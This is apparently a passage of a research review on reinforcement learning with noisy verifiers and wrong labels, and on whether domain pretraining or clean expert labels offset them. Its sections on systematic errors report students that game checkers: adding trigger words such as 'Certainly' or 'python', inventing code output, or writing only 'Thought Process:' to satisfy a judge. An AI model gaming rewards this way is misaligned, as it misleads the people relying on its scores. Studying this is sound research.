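A *false acceptance* is a wrong answer that the checker marks right, and a *false rejection* is a right answer that it marks wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these errors. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rules that match answers tend to reject too many right answers,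 because they may not recognise "0.5" as "1/2". Tests for code tend to accept too many faulty programs, because a few tests can't catch every fault.

### Random errors shrink the reward gap

Suppose a checker accepts a random share a of wrong answers and rejects a random share b of right ones. A right answer then has an expected reward of 1 − b and a wrong one has an expected reward of a, so the gap between them is

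reward gap = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.9 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one, a gap of 0.7. Training still favours right answers, but the signal is weaker than with a perfect checker, which would give a gap of 1. The two MATH-500 checkers would have gaps of about 0.90 and 0.50 if their errors were random.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does to GRPO. If p is the share of the student's answers to a question that are wrong, then in the simplest version of their model

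speed at which p falls = η × reward gap × p²(1 − p)² / σ

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The gap is the only term that can be negative. If it is positive, p eventually falls to zero, however small the gap. At zero there is no systematic progress, and below zero the wrong answers take over. A gap of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. The formula also gives a speed of zero at p = 1, because a student that never finds the right answer gives the checker nothing to reward. When Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, its accuracy rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative.

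Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 20.8 without noise in these experiments. With a gap of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Many training programs also penalise the student for moving far from its original behaviour, in which case the gap affects where training settles as well as how fast it gets there.

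### Why systematic acceptances are different

The derivation treats a and b as fixed, but systematic errors become more or less common as the student changes. Suppose a checker accepts every answer that contains the word "certainly", and the student uses the word in 5% of its answers. At first a is 0.05 and the gap is 0.95. But answers with the word always earn a reward, and other answers earn one only if they are right, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, a is 1, the gap is zero and the student stops improving. A fixed training set can't change in this way, but in reinforcement learning the student generates its own data and can drift towards whatever the checker wrongly accepts.

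Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of decimal numbers, for which a perfect checker exists. The models they trained, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, got about 20% of the sums right before training and about 90% after training with the perfect checker. The researchers then introduced one kind of error at a time into the checker.

| Checker's error | Effect on the student |
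|---|---|
| Random, affecting 20% or 50% of right or of wrong answers | Learns more slowly, ends at a similar accuracy |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting symbol | Learns more slowly, ends at a similar accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Learns much more slowly |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Stalls at a lower accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower accuracy |
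| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

A student can avoid systematic rejections by changing how it writes. When the checker rejected English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. False rejections by real checkers may lower the final score as well as delay learning. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which correcting a rule-based checker's false rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

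The two trigger words had different effects because they accompanied different behaviour. With "Certainly", the student opened with the word and then did the arithmetic. With "python", it wrote code that nobody ran and made up the output. It answered −33.054 when asked for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which is 79.637. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a stall when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage died out as the student improved.

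The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right number, it made fewer errors at the start, but the student ended up worse, presumably because all the errors pushed the student in the same direction. Using the perfect checker at every tenth step mostly rescued the students that had stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.

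They chose these triggers by hand, but students have found similar weaknesses in real checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe a student trained against a language-model judge that ended up writing nothing but "Thought Process:" in 94% of its answers. With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But students don't always learn to exploit the wrong answers that a checker consistently accepts. In one experiment, incomplete tests for Python programs inflated the training reward by about eight points, but the student didn't learn to exploit them and its accuracy on new problems was unaffected.

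### Errors redrawn each time

Four studies from 2026 disagree about how much noise this kind of training tolerates. One reason is that they introduced different errors.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 short Python problems, with three tests per problem and a reward equal to the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, there was a fixed probability that they would flip every test result for all 16 answers to it. On 90 other problems, Qwen3's average reward was 0.890 without noise. It fell by less than one percentage point at noise rates up to 20%, by 1.4 points at 25% and by 2.0 at 30%. The samples are small, and at 20% noise the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance fell much faster at noise rates above 30%. The best score during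 training was 0.900 without noise, 0.817 at 40% and 0.599 at 50%, compared with 0.487 before training.

Flipping a whole group is a mild form of noise because it reverses every advantage exactly. At a 20% noise rate, 80% of the student's updates are correct and 20% are reversed, so the average update is 0.6 times the correct one. Flipping the results of individual answers instead scrambles the ranking within each group. At a 10% noise rate, Qwen3's best score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with group flips, although only two runs used individual flips.

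Plesner and colleagues point out that these experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. They came closer to testing for them by using language models to predict whether each test would pass. The student reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. One would expect this if the student had learned to exploit the smaller judge, but each result comes from a single run, and the two sets of scores come from different problems.

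### Wrong answers in the key

An error in the answer key affects the same question every time. Suppose the key is wrong for a question and 40% of the student's wrong answers match it. The checker rejects every right answer and accepts 40% of the wrong ones, so the reward gap for that question is 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4. If 30% of equally hard questions are like this, the gap calculated from the overall error rates is 1 − 0.12 − 0.3 = 0.58. Flipping the rewards for a random 30% of groups leaves a smaller gap of 0.4, but that gap is positive for every question. The faulty key trains the student toward wrong answers on 30% of the questions, and the student can improve on those only by applying what it learns from the others.

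Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this kind of noise by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers in the answer key. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. They found no safe level of noise. The model's reasoning also became shorter as the noise increased. On problems from AIME, a hard American competition, its answers averaged 1,343 tokens after training with the true key and 932 with an entirely wrong one.

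The student earned more than twice as much reward with the wrong key as with the true one, because it could easily reproduce mistakes it already tended to make. Zhu and Kang call this a *confirmation bias loop*, in which the student becomes surer of its mistakes and explores fewer alternatives. It was less likely to solve a problem in several attempts than before training. A correction designed for random errors did not consistently help, even when given the true noise rate.

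They also tested the effect of human annotation errors, using a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They checked 600 examples and corrected 372, or 62%. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate when trained on the corrected version. This is good evidence that real annotation errors do harm, though the noise rate here was far above 20% or 30%.

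Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also used the student's mistakes in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, but reached a more optimistic conclusion. In a set of up to 2,048 questions, they replaced some of the correct answers with the student's most frequent wrong answer. Up to a noise rate of 30%, most students scored about as well as those trained on only correct answers. Qwen2.5 models tolerated 70% noise in maths and science. The scores of Qwen on graph puzzles and of Llama 3 models on maths and science declined once the noise rate reached 50%.

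These findings differ less than they seem to. Zhu and Kang count a loss of 1.5 points at 10% noise as harm, but Rahman and colleagues might still call a loss of that size "close". The choice of questions may also matter. Rahman and colleagues kept only questions that the student had answered correctly in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so it was already able to find the right answer to each one.

### Wrong answers that the student never gives

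A wrong label can reward a student model only for answers that the model produces, so *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *inactive* wrong labels, which the student never produces, from *active* ones, which it sometimes does. With an inactive label, the checker rejects every answer, so all advantages are zero and the student learns nothing from the question. With an active label, the reward gap is negative.

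They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths questions. The table shows its average score on six maths benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

| Share of labels that are wrong | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% inactive labels, the student still improved by more than 11 points, but with 90% active labels it ended up worse than it started. On three benchmarks in other subjects, the gap was already large at 50%, where the student averaged 57.2 with inactive labels and 49.1 with active ones. The active labels were a particularly harsh test because Yang and colleagues drew them from the student's current wrong answers throughout training. If a wrong label is fixed, the student may stop producing the answer that matches it.

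One result from Zhu and Kang seems to conflict with this. They trained a student with random numbers as the answer key, which its answers would rarely match, and its accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below its starting point. However, any correct answers in their key were there by chance, so nearly all the rewards must have gone to answers that happened to match a random number. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, at least 10% of the labels were correct.

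### Noise that wasn't noise

Part of the earlier optimism rested on training data that was less noisy than assumed. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers that were supposedly all wrong, and its accuracy on MATH-500 came within 5% of that of a model trained on the true answers. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker failed to recognise the right answer written in a different form.

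They then had one language model list every valid answer to each problem and another compare these with the supposedly wrong answers. This removed 16.4% of the dataset and left 12,769 problems. A student trained on the remaining problems scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on true answers. It did about as well as a student rewarded for any answer in the requested format, so training probably did not make it better at mathematics.

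Cleaning can't explain the tolerance that Plesner and colleagues found, because they flipped known test results at a known rate. It might explain some of the tolerance that Rahman and colleagues found. If some of the students' most frequent "wrong" answers were right answers in an unfamiliar form, the true noise rates were lower than stated.

### What the model already knew

Shao and colleagues also tried rewards that were unrelated to the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 with true rewards, even though the reward gap was zero and the student should have learned nothing. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved. GRPO's limit on the size of each update may favour behaviour the model already shows, or the model's training data may have included the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500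 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Models also differ in how they respond to randomly flipped rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues (2025), in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the reward gap was still 0.4.

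Rahman and colleagues link this difference to how quickly a student masters its training questions. They trained students on eight correctly labelled questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's training reward rose for 302 steps, by which point the model had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. Llama 3.2 3B's reward reached its maximum after 55 steps, when the model had gained 10.8 points. Students whose reward levelled off sooner were generally less robust to wrong labels. On maths, Llama's training reward was almost the same at every noise rate, which suggests that it fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones. According to a language-model judge, Llama's written reasoning often failed to support its correct answers, as one would expect if it had memorised them.

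The two model families differ in many ways, but a model's knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than its family. Qwen behaved like Llama on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text, and Llama became more tolerant of noisy labels after training on maths text and worked solutions. This limits how far the optimistic results extend, because 44 of the 46 studies that train a model in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

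### Letting the student correct the key

A student that is competent in the subject can also help find the wrong labels. When Yang and colleagues trained a student on labels that were half wrong, its most frequent answer at first became more accurate at a similar pace on correctly and wrongly labelled questions, probably because a method learned on one question also works on others. Accuracy on the wrongly labelled questions fell behind only later.

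Their remedy, *online label refinement*, waits for an initial period (five epochs in the best setting), then replaces a label with the student's most frequent answer if that answer's share of the group has been rising and it has most often been the top answer in earlier epochs. With half the labels wrong, this raised the average maths score from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive labels and from 35.5 to 41.9 for active ones. More than 90% of the selected answers were right. With 90% active labels, the score rose only from 21.7 to 25.1, about where the student had started.

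A mistake that the student makes consistently can also satisfy both conditions. The theory behind the method assumes that the student initially assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong label. That assumption may often be false when the labels are the student's most common mistakes.

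## Training on domain text before training on noisy labels

Wrong labels tend to harm a model less if it has already learned about the subject of the task, so a developer may want to add a stage of *domain pretraining* before training on the labels. In this stage, a model that has finished its general pretraining continues learning to predict text, but only unlabelled text from the task's field, such as film reviews or X-ray reports. It then trains on the annotator's labels in the usual way. The annotator's errors can't affect domain pretraining because that stage uses no labels.

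Domain pretraining may make any student more accurate, whatever the quality of its labels. It may also help more when the labels are noisy than when they are clean, but there is far less evidence for this than for the general benefit.

### The standard procedure

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, continued RoBERTa's pretraining on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews, making a single pass over 2 to 8 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each version on two classification tasks from its field.

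The results ranged from a large gain to none. F1 rose from 63.0 to 75.4 on classifying why one research paper cites another, a task with 1,688 labelled examples. It stayed at 93.9 on sorting news articles by topic, which had 115,000 labelled examples.

A variant that takes less compute continues training only on the text of the task's own examples, without their labels. On five of the eight tasks, this worked better than training on the much larger collections of domain text, and doing both in turn usually worked best. Anyone with a noisily labelled dataset can use this variant, because the dataset already contains the text.

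Gururangan and colleagues did not vary the noise rate, so their results support only the general benefit.

### Why noisy labels might gain more

Training on domain text first may help by making the relevant distinction more prominent in the model, or more *salient*, as Burns and colleagues put it. They cite a 2017 finding that a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews came to represent sentiment internally. If a student model already separates praise from criticism, the labels only have to show that the user wants this distinction and which side to call "positive".

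This could matter more when the labels are noisy. Suppose an annotator mislabels each of 100 positive training reviews independently with 40% probability. A student that treats all 100 as one kind of text will usually learn the right label, because the wrong label is in the majority only about 2% of the time. A student that divides them into 20 unrelated kinds, with five examples of each, will learn the wrong label for about 32% of those kinds. Without annotation errors, both students would label every review correctly.

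This argument doesn't apply to systematic errors. If a keyword program treats every double negative as criticism, its labels follow a slightly different distinction from the true one. Training on many film reviews may make praise and criticism more prominent in the student, but it may also teach the student to recognise double negatives, which makes the program's error easier to learn.

Training on noisy labels can also provide some of the benefit of training on domain text. Burns and colleagues measured how prominent the true distinction was in a model's internal activations by training a linear classifier on them with true labels. The classifier's average accuracy on a group of language tasks was 72% before the model was fine-tuned and 78% after it was fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on noisy labels therefore made the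 true distinction easier to detect with a linear classifier, even though the labels were often wrong. Domain pretraining may add little if noisy labels are plentiful.

### A two-by-two test

Separating the two claims takes four students: with and without domain pretraining, each trained on clean and on noisy labels. The quantity of interest is

extra benefit under noise = gain with noisy labels − gain with clean labels

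where each gain is the accuracy with domain pretraining minus the accuracy without it. If domain pretraining raises accuracy from 90% to 92% with clean labels and from 70% to 78% with noisy ones, the gains are 2 and 8 points, and the extra benefit is 6 points.

This number can mislead, because a student trained on noisy labels has more errors to correct. In the example, domain pretraining removes 2 of 10 points of error with clean labels (20%) and 8 of 30 with noisy labels (27%), so the extra benefit is much smaller when measured as a share of the errors. The clean and noisy datasets should also be the same size, since domain pretraining tends to matter less when labels are plentiful.

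### The full test on images

In *Pre-Train To Gain*, Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025) tested all four combinations on images. They first trained a network on the CIFAR-10 training images, without the labels, to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same photograph, such as a cropped one and a recoloured one, and different representations to different photographs. They then trained it for ten epochs on labels with random errors. They compared it with a network trained from scratch and one that started from general pretraining on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

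| Wrong labels | No pretraining | General pretraining | Domain pretraining | Errors removed by domain pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% | 32% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% | 31% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% | 36% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% | 44% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% | 41% |

The gain over no pretraining grew from 5 points with clean labels to 30 points with 80% noise, but the share of errors that pretraining removed grew only from 32% to 41%. Both measures support an extra benefit under random noise, though it is much smaller by the second. Domain pretraining was no better than general pretraining until the noise rate reached 40%.

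Domain pretraining helped little more on labels with human errors than on clean labels. It gained 5.4 points on clean labels, 4.4 when human workers had mislabelled about 10% of the images, and 6.0 when they had mislabelled about 40%. With 40% random errors, it gained 9.8. The pattern was the same on a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the gains were 3.2 points on clean labels, 3.7 with 40% human errors and 9.0 with 40% random errors. This may be because people confuse images that look alike, and a network trained without labels also represents such images similarly. The tests with human errors also used half as much pretraining, but that is a less likely explanation because the gains had mostly levelled off by that point.

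Measurements of the networks' internal representations fit the proposed mechanism. After domain pretraining, images of the same class formed clusters before the network had seen any labels, while the ImageNet features showed no such separation. The networks were then trained on labels with 60% random errors and given a standard score for how compact and well separated the classes were. The score was 0.27 with domain pretraining, 0.13 with general pretraining and 0.08 with neither. In a longer run on the 100-class dataset, the network with domain pretraining also memorised wrong labels more slowly.

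One of the datasets, Clothing-1M, contains about a million pictures of clothes with labels that an automatic annotator collected from the web, roughly 40% of them wrong. Domain pretraining gave higher accuracy on this dataset than general pretraining or no pretraining. The experiment had no clean version of the same labels for comparison, so it can't show whether noise increased the benefit.

Language models have nearly always had general pretraining, so the more relevant question is whether adding domain pretraining helps. Szczecina and colleagues tested this on outlining objects in photographs, with only about 1,500 training images. Domain pretraining alone did much worse than general pretraining, but general pretraining followed by domain pretraining did better than either. Its advantage over general pretraining alone grew once at least half of the objects had random wrong labels. Of their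 experiments, this sequence is the closest to the usual procedure for language models, although the label errors were still random.

### Medical reports

The evidence from text is less complete. When Smit and colleagues developed CheXbert in 2020, they compared ordinary BERT with BlueBERT, which was further pretrained on medical abstracts and clinical notes. They used X-ray reports labelled by the rule-based program and 1,000 reports labelled by experts. In some runs they added paraphrases of the expert-labelled reports, made by translating them into German and back. The table gives F1 against a radiologist's labels.

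| Training labels | BERT | BlueBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 0.705 | 0.741 |
| Expert labels with paraphrases | 0.729 | 0.770 |
| Rule labels, then expert labels with paraphrases | 0.795 | 0.798 |
| Rule labels only | 0.755 | Not reported |

Medical pretraining raised F1 by about 0.04 when the students had only expert labels, but by just 0.003 when they had trained on the rule labels too. One explanation is that BERT had already learned enough of the language of radiology from the 190,000 labelled reports. Another is that there was little room to improve, since a second radiologist scored only 0.805 on the same test.

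As a step towards CheXbert, Smit and colleagues trained a medically pretrained model on noisy labels alone, but they scored it only against the program's own labels. They therefore did not report the score that would show the effect of medical pretraining in this setting. The model reached an F1 of 0.977, the same as ordinary BERT, so the two models copied the program about equally closely, though they could have differed in which of its errors they copied.

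Medical pretraining didn't always help with expert labels either. BioBERT, which was further pretrained on 18 billion words of medical research text, scored 0.616, well below ordinary BERT. Clinical BioBERT, which adds two million clinical notes, scored 0.677. Smit and colleagues suggest that these models did worse because they differ from BlueBERT in vocabulary, maximum text length and other settings. If so, neither their lower scores nor BlueBERT's gain can be attributed to domain text alone.

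Nowak, Biesner and colleagues (2023) come closer to filling the gap in *Transformer-based structuring of free-text radiology report databases*. They tagged six findings, such as fluid around the lungs or a misplaced catheter, in German X-ray reports from an intensive care unit. They used two BERT models, a public one pretrained on German medical text from the web and one they pretrained on 81,961 of the hospital's own reports. The table shows the average F1, in percent, after fine-tuning on manual labels or on labels from a rule-based program.

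| Training labels | Public medical text | Hospital's own reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 manual | 59.8 | 70.9 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 manual | 64.5 | 85.6 | 21.1 |
| 2,000 manual | 84.1 | 91.4 | 7.3 |
| 7,000 manual | 91.5 | 94.7 | 3.2 |
| 14,580 manual | 94.7 | 95.5 | 0.8 |
| 81,961 from rules | 75.0 | 75.2 | 0.2 |

Pretraining on the hospital's reports made a large difference with a few thousand manual labels or fewer, but none with the rule labels. Both students trained on the rule labels matched the rules' own score of 75.1, and they copied even the rules' worst failures. On misplaced catheters, for example, the rules had an F1 of 36.9 and the two students 37.3 and 38.1, while students trained on all the manual labels scored around 90.

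Both models had some medical pretraining, so the experiment compares general medical text with text from the same hospital, which isn't quite the two-by-two test. The rule-labelled set was also more than five times as large as the largest manual one, and the manual results suggest that the two models would have differed little at that size even with clean labels. But the students trained on 14,580 manual labels had little room to improve, while those trained on rule labels scored 20 points lower, and pretraining on the hospital's own text recovered none of that gap.

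Domain pretraining also did not prevent harm from an annotator that missed half the terms it was meant to find. In *Named Entity Recognition with Small Strongly Labeled and Large Weakly Labeled Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained students to find brands, product types and similar terms in searches on a shopping website. Every student had domain pretraining on such searches. With 187,000 manually labelled searches, the F1 was 79.3. The researchers then mixed in 22 million searches with automatic labels derived from shoppers' behaviour, which covered only 49.5% of the terms. The student's recall fell from 79.2% to 50.2%, evidently because it had learned to skip the kinds of terms the annotator missed, and its F1 fell to 59.8.

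The result was less consistent for disease names, where a dictionary had found 81% of the names and 94% of its labels were right. Mixing in those labels raised F1 from 85.2 to 89.0 on one test set but lowered it from 89.2 to 78.8 on another. Domain pretraining didn't prevent that drop. It may have reduced it, but Jiang and colleagues did not train any students without domain pretraining for comparison.

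### Chat preferences

The most encouraging result with language models comes from predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task on which Burns and colleagues had their lowest PGRs. Each example contains a request or conversation and at least two answers, which people have ranked. Before training the student on the annotator's labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations and all their answers. They ignored the rankings and included the lowest-ranked answers, so this stage should not have revealed which answers were better.

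The extra stage improved students whether their labels were noisy or true, so Burns and colleagues also applied it to the ceiling model. The PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also used true labels to choose the best point to stop training, the PGR reached 30% to 40%, similar to the PGR from ordinary training on their other tasks.

The stage can raise PGR even if it helps no more with noisy labels than with true ones. Suppose the annotator scores 60%, the student trained on its labels scores 62%, and the ceiling model trained on true labels scores 80%. The PGR is then 2/20, or 0.10. If the stage adds three points to both the student and the ceiling, they score 65% and 83%, and the PGR more than doubles to 5/23, or 0.22. The higher PGR is therefore good evidence that the stage helps on this task in general, but showing that it helps more under noise would require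 comparing the student's gain in accuracy with the ceiling's.

Burns and colleagues caution that the text may have leaked what good answers look like to the student, even without the rankings, because some of the answers in the dataset come from people or from stronger models. A developer supervising a model more capable than any available expert would have no such text. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the test with answers from weaker models only, but leave this to future work.

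### Preparation for noisy rewards

Domain text can also prepare a student for reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues tested this in 2026 on Llama 3.2 3B, which had learned little from noisy rewards in their other experiments. They continued pretraining one copy on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left another unchanged. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same 43,500 maths problems, using either the final solution alone or a long chain of reasoning.

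The four resulting students were then trained with reinforcement learning in three difficult settings. The first had only eight training problems. The second had no answer key and rewarded the student for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. In the third, 70% of the answers in the key were wrong. The table shows the improvement on new problems.

| Preparation | Eight problems | Own most frequent answer | 70% wrong key |
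|---|---|---|---|
| Final solutions | None | None | None |
| Worked reasoning | Modest | Modest | None |
| Maths text, then final solutions | None | None | Modest |
| Maths text, then worked reasoning | Largest | Largest | Largest |

With the wrong key, only the students that had read the mathematical text improved. With eight problems or self-agreement, worked reasoning mattered most, and the mathematical text increased its effect. In these two settings, the 52 billion extra tokens helped little when the student had seen only final solutions, so additional computation can't explain the results.

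Rahman and colleagues think the preparation works by making the student's reasoning more *faithful*, meaning that the written steps support the final answer. The student with both kinds of preparation had the highest share of answers supported by their steps. This would help when some labels are wrong, because a valid method carries over to other problems.

The experiment has no matching run with a fully correct key. The mathematical text might have helped just as much there, in which case its benefit would be unrelated to noise. However, worked reasoning alone failed to help only when the key was wrong, which may suggest that noise played a role.

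### Conditions for a benefit

Domain pretraining is most likely to help when labels are few and their errors are close to random. It is a poor way to make up for an annotator's large, consistent gaps, as the German X-ray reports and the shopping searches show. Its benefit also depends on the text and the model.

Continued training on a field's text helps most when that text differs greatly from the general pretraining data. Gururangan and colleagues estimated this difference by comparing the 10,000 most common words in each field with those in text like RoBERTa's original training data. News and reviews overlapped strongly with that text, while computer science and biomedical papers did not. Continued training raised scores on the two computer science tasks by 12.4 and 3.5 points. Continued training on news made the model slightly worse at predicting news text, presumably because it had already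 seen so much of it.

A stronger general model may already have learned the field. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with the general models they were built on. After fine-tuning on each task, the medical versions were only 1.6 points more accurate on average on medical knowledge questions, and no better on questions about clinical notes. The general models may have read much of the same medical literature in their original pretraining. On a public medical leaderboard at the time, the general Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outscored a 70-billion-parameter medical model built on the older Llama 2.

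These comparisons didn't vary label noise, and several of the medical models were trained on instructions and exam questions as well as plain text. They still suggest that the large gains measured on BERT and RoBERTa don't reliably predict how much a newer model would gain. Private or unusual text, such as one hospital's reports, is more likely to contain material missing from the general model's training data.

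Domain pretraining can also make a model forget useful things. When Gururangan and colleagues trained RoBERTa on text from a field unrelated to the task, it usually did worse than with no extra training. Training on product reviews, for example, lowered its F1 on classifying relations between chemicals and proteins from 81.9 to 79.4.

Training on text from roughly the right field can also make a model worse. Jeong and colleagues compared medical and general models on questions about clinical notes. They included three solved examples in the prompt and chose the best prompt for each model separately. The medical version was significantly worse in 56.7% of the comparisons and better in 26.7%. Much of its extra training text came from published research, which differs from clinical notes in vocabulary, grammar and layout.

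## Clean labels before, after or instead of noisy labels

A few labels from experts can correct an annotator's systematic errors, which domain text alone did not. These *clean labels* are expensive, so a developer may have a hundred of them and many thousands of noisy ones. The developer can train on the clean labels before the noisy ones, train on them afterward, mix the two, or use only the clean labels. The developer can also use clean labels to decide when to stop training, but training on them usually works better.

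The most evidence supports training on the noisy labels first and the clean labels last. Few studies have directly tested the reverse order. With enough clean labels, the noisy ones often add very little.

### What each order does

The keyword program labels reviews with double negatives, such as "not a bad film", as negative. Suppose a tenth of all reviews contain a double negative, and a developer has 5,000 reviews labeled by the program and 100 with clean labels. The noisy set has 500 double negatives labeled "negative", and the clean set has 10 labeled "positive".

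If the clean labels come last, the student first learns the program's rule. It then trains on the clean labels, where all 10 double negatives contradict that rule. The last stage has the most influence on the final model because no later training undoes it.

A student trained on the clean labels first starts the noisy stage better able to make the intended distinction. If the annotator's errors are random, using that distinction may then be the easiest way to fit the noisy labels. But the keyword program's 500 wrong labels all train the student towards the same rule, so a long noisy stage will probably erase what it learned from 10 clean examples.

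When the two sets are mixed, their labels conflict on double negatives, and the loss there is lowest when the student's probability for "positive" equals the clean labels' share of the training. Pooling all 5,100 reviews makes that share about 2%. If half of every batch is clean, the share is 50%, so the student gives both labels equal probability. The student could also memorise the 10 clean reviews with double negatives, but that wouldn't help with new ones.

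Discarding the noisy labels removes the program's error completely, but the student then has only 100 reviews from which to learn the whole task.

### Training on clean labels alone

In *Weaker Than You Think* (2023), Zhu and colleagues argued that discarding the noisy labels and training only on clean ones is often good enough. Elaborate methods for noisy labels had used clean held-out sets of up to 12,000 examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on those held-out sets beat the six methods tested in all but one case.

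Zhu and colleagues then reduced the number of clean labels. They compared direct fine-tuning with COSINE, one of the best elaborate methods, in which the student also learns from its own confident predictions. COSINE trained on the noisy labels and used the clean ones only as held-out data.

With fewer than five clean examples per class, COSINE, which trains on noisy labels, did better than fine-tuning on the clean examples. With 10 per class, fine-tuning with LoRA beat COSINE on three of the four text classification datasets. On the fourth, news topics, COSINE still led LoRA by about 1% at 20 examples per class, though another lightweight form of fine-tuning beat COSINE. For classifying relations, fine-tuning took 10 to 20 clean examples per class to get ahead of COSINE. For finding names, 50 clean sentences were enough on one dataset and 400 on the other, where COSINE had more than 100,000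 noisy sentences.

The students trained on clean labels needed no held-out data. Zhu and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset and trained for 6,000 steps, far longer than necessary, and found that overfitting the small clean set did no harm. They add that writing good rules for generating noisy labels takes someone who knows both the subject and how to program. That person might produce a small set of clean labels faster.

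### Noisy labels first, clean labels last

COSINE was at a disadvantage in that comparison because it never trained on the clean labels. Zhu and colleagues therefore took models already trained on noisy labels and trained them further on the clean ones. This usually improved the models, even with only five clean examples per class.

The second stage also removed most of the advantage of the elaborate methods. With 50 clean examples per class, ordinary fine-tuning on noisy labels and then on clean ones matched or beat the two best methods on every dataset. One of those methods, L2R, gained less from the second stage and sometimes got worse. It had already used the clean labels to weight each noisy example, so the second stage may have given it little new information.

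With those 50 clean examples per class, or 500 sentences for finding names, the noisy stage added less than 1% over clean labels alone on six of the eight datasets.

Zhu and colleagues also tried mixing the clean and noisy labels, either by pooling them all or by making each batch half clean. In most cases, both methods did worse than training on noisy labels and then clean ones, sometimes by a large margin. One would expect this if the two sets train the model toward different answers wherever the rules are wrong.

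The noisy stage helped more with chest X-ray reports. Smit and colleagues' student reached an F1 of 0.705 when trained on expert labels alone, 0.755 on noisy labels alone, and 0.775 on noisy labels followed by expert labels. The gain from adding the expert stage is uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals before and after it overlap (0.731 to 0.774 and 0.753 to 0.795). But the final system, CheXbert, which adds medical pretraining and paraphrased reports, beat the rule-based program by 0.055 (interval 0.039 to 0.070).

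The benefit may be larger partly because each report needs 14 labels, some for rare conditions. The 1,000 expert-labelled reports may contain only a few examples of a rare condition, while the rules supply many more.

CheXbert corrected errors that a model trained on the rule-based labels had copied, such as the blank label for "mildly enlarged heart". It also correctly classified "heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range" as a negative finding. Training on the expert labels took about half an hour, compared with seven hours for the rule-based labels.

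### A smaller second stage

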